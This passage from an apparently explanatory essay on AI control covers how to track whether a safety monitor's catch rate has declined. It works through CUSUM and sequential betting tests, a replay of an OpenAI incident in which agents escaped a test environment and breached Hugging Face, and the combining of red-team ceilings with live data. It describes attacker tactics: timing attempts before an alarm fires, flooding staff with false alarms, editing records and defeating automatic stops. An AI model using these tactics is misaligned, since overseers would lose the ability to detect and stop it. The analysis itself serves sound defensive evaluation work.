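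$$h = \ln 1{,}000 = 6.91.$$

While the monitor catches 95%, an average week has one miss and 19 catches, which push the score down by about 1. At 85%, three misses and 17 catches raise it by

$$3 \times 1.099 - 17 \times 0.111 = 1.41.$$

The average gain is about 0.0702 per test, so the delay before an alarm is roughly

$$\frac{6.91}{0.0702} \approx 98 \text{ tests},$$

or about five weeks.

An attacker that made one independent attempt a week would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in that time, compared with 23% before the catch rate fell. If it could tell that the monitor had weakened, it might need only one attempt, which would have a 15% chance of success and would probably come long before the alarm.

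Evaluators can shorten the delay by lowering the threshold of 6.91, which is stricter than necessary. It would cause a false alarm less than once in 20,000 tests of a monitor that hadn't changed. A threshold of about 3.7 brings the rate close to one per 1,000 and cuts the delay to about 45 tests, a little over two weeks. Planting more tests also helps, since at 200 a week even 98 tests take only half a week. A classifier may handle that many easily, but so many imitation attacks would take up human reviewers' time and make them unusually alert.

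The delay also depends on how far the catch rate falls. With the stricter threshold, a fall to 50% would set off the alarm after about 15 tests. If the monitor stopped working altogether, the alarm would go off after seven misses in a row, which would take two or three days. But a fall to 90%, which would double the miss rate, could last more than three months before an alarm.

Very good monitors are the hardest to track in this way because they rarely miss. If the miss rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, even a CUSUM designed for that change would need about 500 tests to detect it, or nearly six months at 20 a week. Throughout that time, the attacker would be ten times as likely to succeed as before.

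### Looking at the results every week

A standard statistical test has a 5% error rate only if evaluators run it once, at a time they choose in advance. If they repeat the test every week as the data grow, and stop at the first result that indicates a problem, they will wrongly fail roughly a third of unchanged monitors within a year.

Statisticians avoid this with sequential tests, whose error rate stays valid however often anyone looks. One type works like a bet. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the monitor's miss rate is at most 5%. Each miss triples the stake, and each catch reduces it to $0.85/0.95$, or about 89%, of what it was. If the miss rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

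$$0.05 \times 3 + 0.95 \times \frac{0.85}{0.95} = 1,$$

so the evaluator can't expect to make money. In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 in such a game is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every test, reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim.

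The tests don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of a miss stays at or below 5% after every possible history. This is the same kind of condition that lets a worst-case bound ignore timing.

However, a good start makes this test slow to detect a later decline. After ten weeks at a 95% catch rate, the stake will typically have shrunk to about 1/25,000. If the catch rate then falls to 85%, the stake takes more than nine weeks to grow to 20. CUSUM uses the same bet but resets the stake to 1 whenever it falls below that, so it reacts faster. But it will eventually cause a false alarm even if the monitor never changes. A developer could use the simple bet to check whether a new monitor meets its target, then use CUSUM to watch for later decline.

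### Replaying a known incident

Developers can also test a monitor on records of a real incident. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists such tests alongside simulated attacks, audits of current activity and red-teaming. One of the recorded incidents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

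In October, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its new monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI believes this would have given its responders time to stop the agents before they reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

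This is plausible if the responders follow OpenAI's rules. SecurityWeek reports that when a high-priority alert comes in, responders must pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, they would have paused the agents about an hour after the escape.

The replay shows that the new system recognises this behaviour and how quickly it does so. OpenAI can also repeat the replay after every update to check that the system hasn't lost this ability.

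But it is weak evidence about the catch rate for other incidents. Even if this incident had been chosen at random, one catch in one trial would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a catch rate as low as 5%. And OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so its engineers already knew what the system had to catch.

Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* adds that OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors during the original evaluations. The replay therefore compares the new system with no such monitoring, so some of the improvement may come from switching monitors on rather than making them better. OpenAI did the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check.

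A recording can't react to the monitor either, while real agents that were blocked might have tried something else. And a replay of one incident doesn't show how many false alarms the system would cause in ordinary work. A team that gets a hundred alerts a day might take longer to deal with a real one.

OpenAI also cites a live case from September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. This is better evidence because the engineers didn't have a recording of it beforehand. But it is only one catch, and nobody would have reported a similar escape that the monitors missed.

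Replays would be more informative if the developer withheld some incidents from the people who build the monitor. If the monitor then caught all 20 of 20 withheld incidents, the developer could be 95% confident that its catch rate for incidents like those was at least 86%. This result would cover only the kinds of incident that somebody had noticed and recorded.

### Using the ceiling and the estimates together

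Red-team ceilings and live estimates have different weaknesses, so a developer can use both. Before deployment, the developer uses the ceiling to decide whether to release the system and what permissions to give it. During deployment, the developer uses planted tests, audits and usage data to check that the conditions behind the ceiling still hold. If these checks signal a problem, the developer restricts the system and has the red team test it again.

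OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage of development or deployment, and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape from its training environments. The Indian Express reports that the company's September training guidelines recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. Tamper-proof records matter for estimates too, because an AI system that can edit its records can distort the measured catch rate.

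Outside evaluators could check some of the conditions. monika_j and Hobbhahn want them to test, for example, whether monitors cover every internal deployment, would detect a rogue deployment, and are trustworthy. A planted test can reveal that a monitor has stopped working, but evaluators can plant tests only in deployments they know about.

The original decision has to account for the delay before an alarm. Suppose the red team's best attack gets through 5% of the time, and evaluators plant 20 copies of it a week. As the CUSUM example showed, the true miss rate could rise to 15% and stay there for about five weeks before an alarm. If the attacker needs only one attempt and can choose its moment, the developer should base its decision on 15%. The ceiling has to cover every condition that the developer wouldn't notice and correct in time.

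In return, the developer can leave out of the worst case any condition that it would correct in time. The most obvious one is a switched-off monitor, which raises the ceiling to 100%. Planted tests alone would detect this too slowly, because the agent would have two or three days before the alarm. But the developer can leave out this condition if the system stops automatically whenever the monitor fails to respond. The developer would still need a red team to try to defeat the automatic stop.

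Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't affect a decision, so the alarm also has to change what the developer does. If the developer calls the red team back after every alarm, one false alarm per 1,000 tests would mean about one unnecessary recall a year. That may be acceptable, but the developer should commit to the recalls beforehand, because its staff will be tempted to explain away an alarm that interrupts their work.

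Adding live estimates to a red-team ceiling helps most with the objection that red-team results go out of date, provided that the monitor has changed and not the attacker. Planted copies of last year's best attack won't reveal that this year's AI systems have learned better attacks, so a new version still needs a red-team test even if every live estimate looks normal. OpenAI's guidelines suggest keeping the red team up to date by attacking the test environments with versions of the model that is still in training.

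The combination only partly answers the complaint that ceilings are too loose. Live data can justify dropping some pessimistic assumptions about the monitor, for example if classifier updates never go live before a re-test, but not assuming that the attacker is less skilled than the red team, because a patient attacker would leave the same clean record. If the ceiling is still above the limit after a year with no sign of an attack, the developer has to add safeguards or restrict the system.

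It also doesn't find every unknown route, although audits and minor incidents give the developer more chances to notice one early. The developer is most likely to do so when an AI system first uses the route clumsily or for something harmless.

Brown and Cox's objection is weaker here, because the developer no longer bases the decision to deploy on a guess about where or when an attack will come. But an attacker could still exploit the alarm by waiting for the monitor to weaken and striking before enough planted tests have failed, or by causing so many false alarms that the staff raise the threshold. To find such weaknesses, a red team has to attack the whole arrangement, including the monitor, the planted tests, the alarm rule and the people who respond to the alarm.
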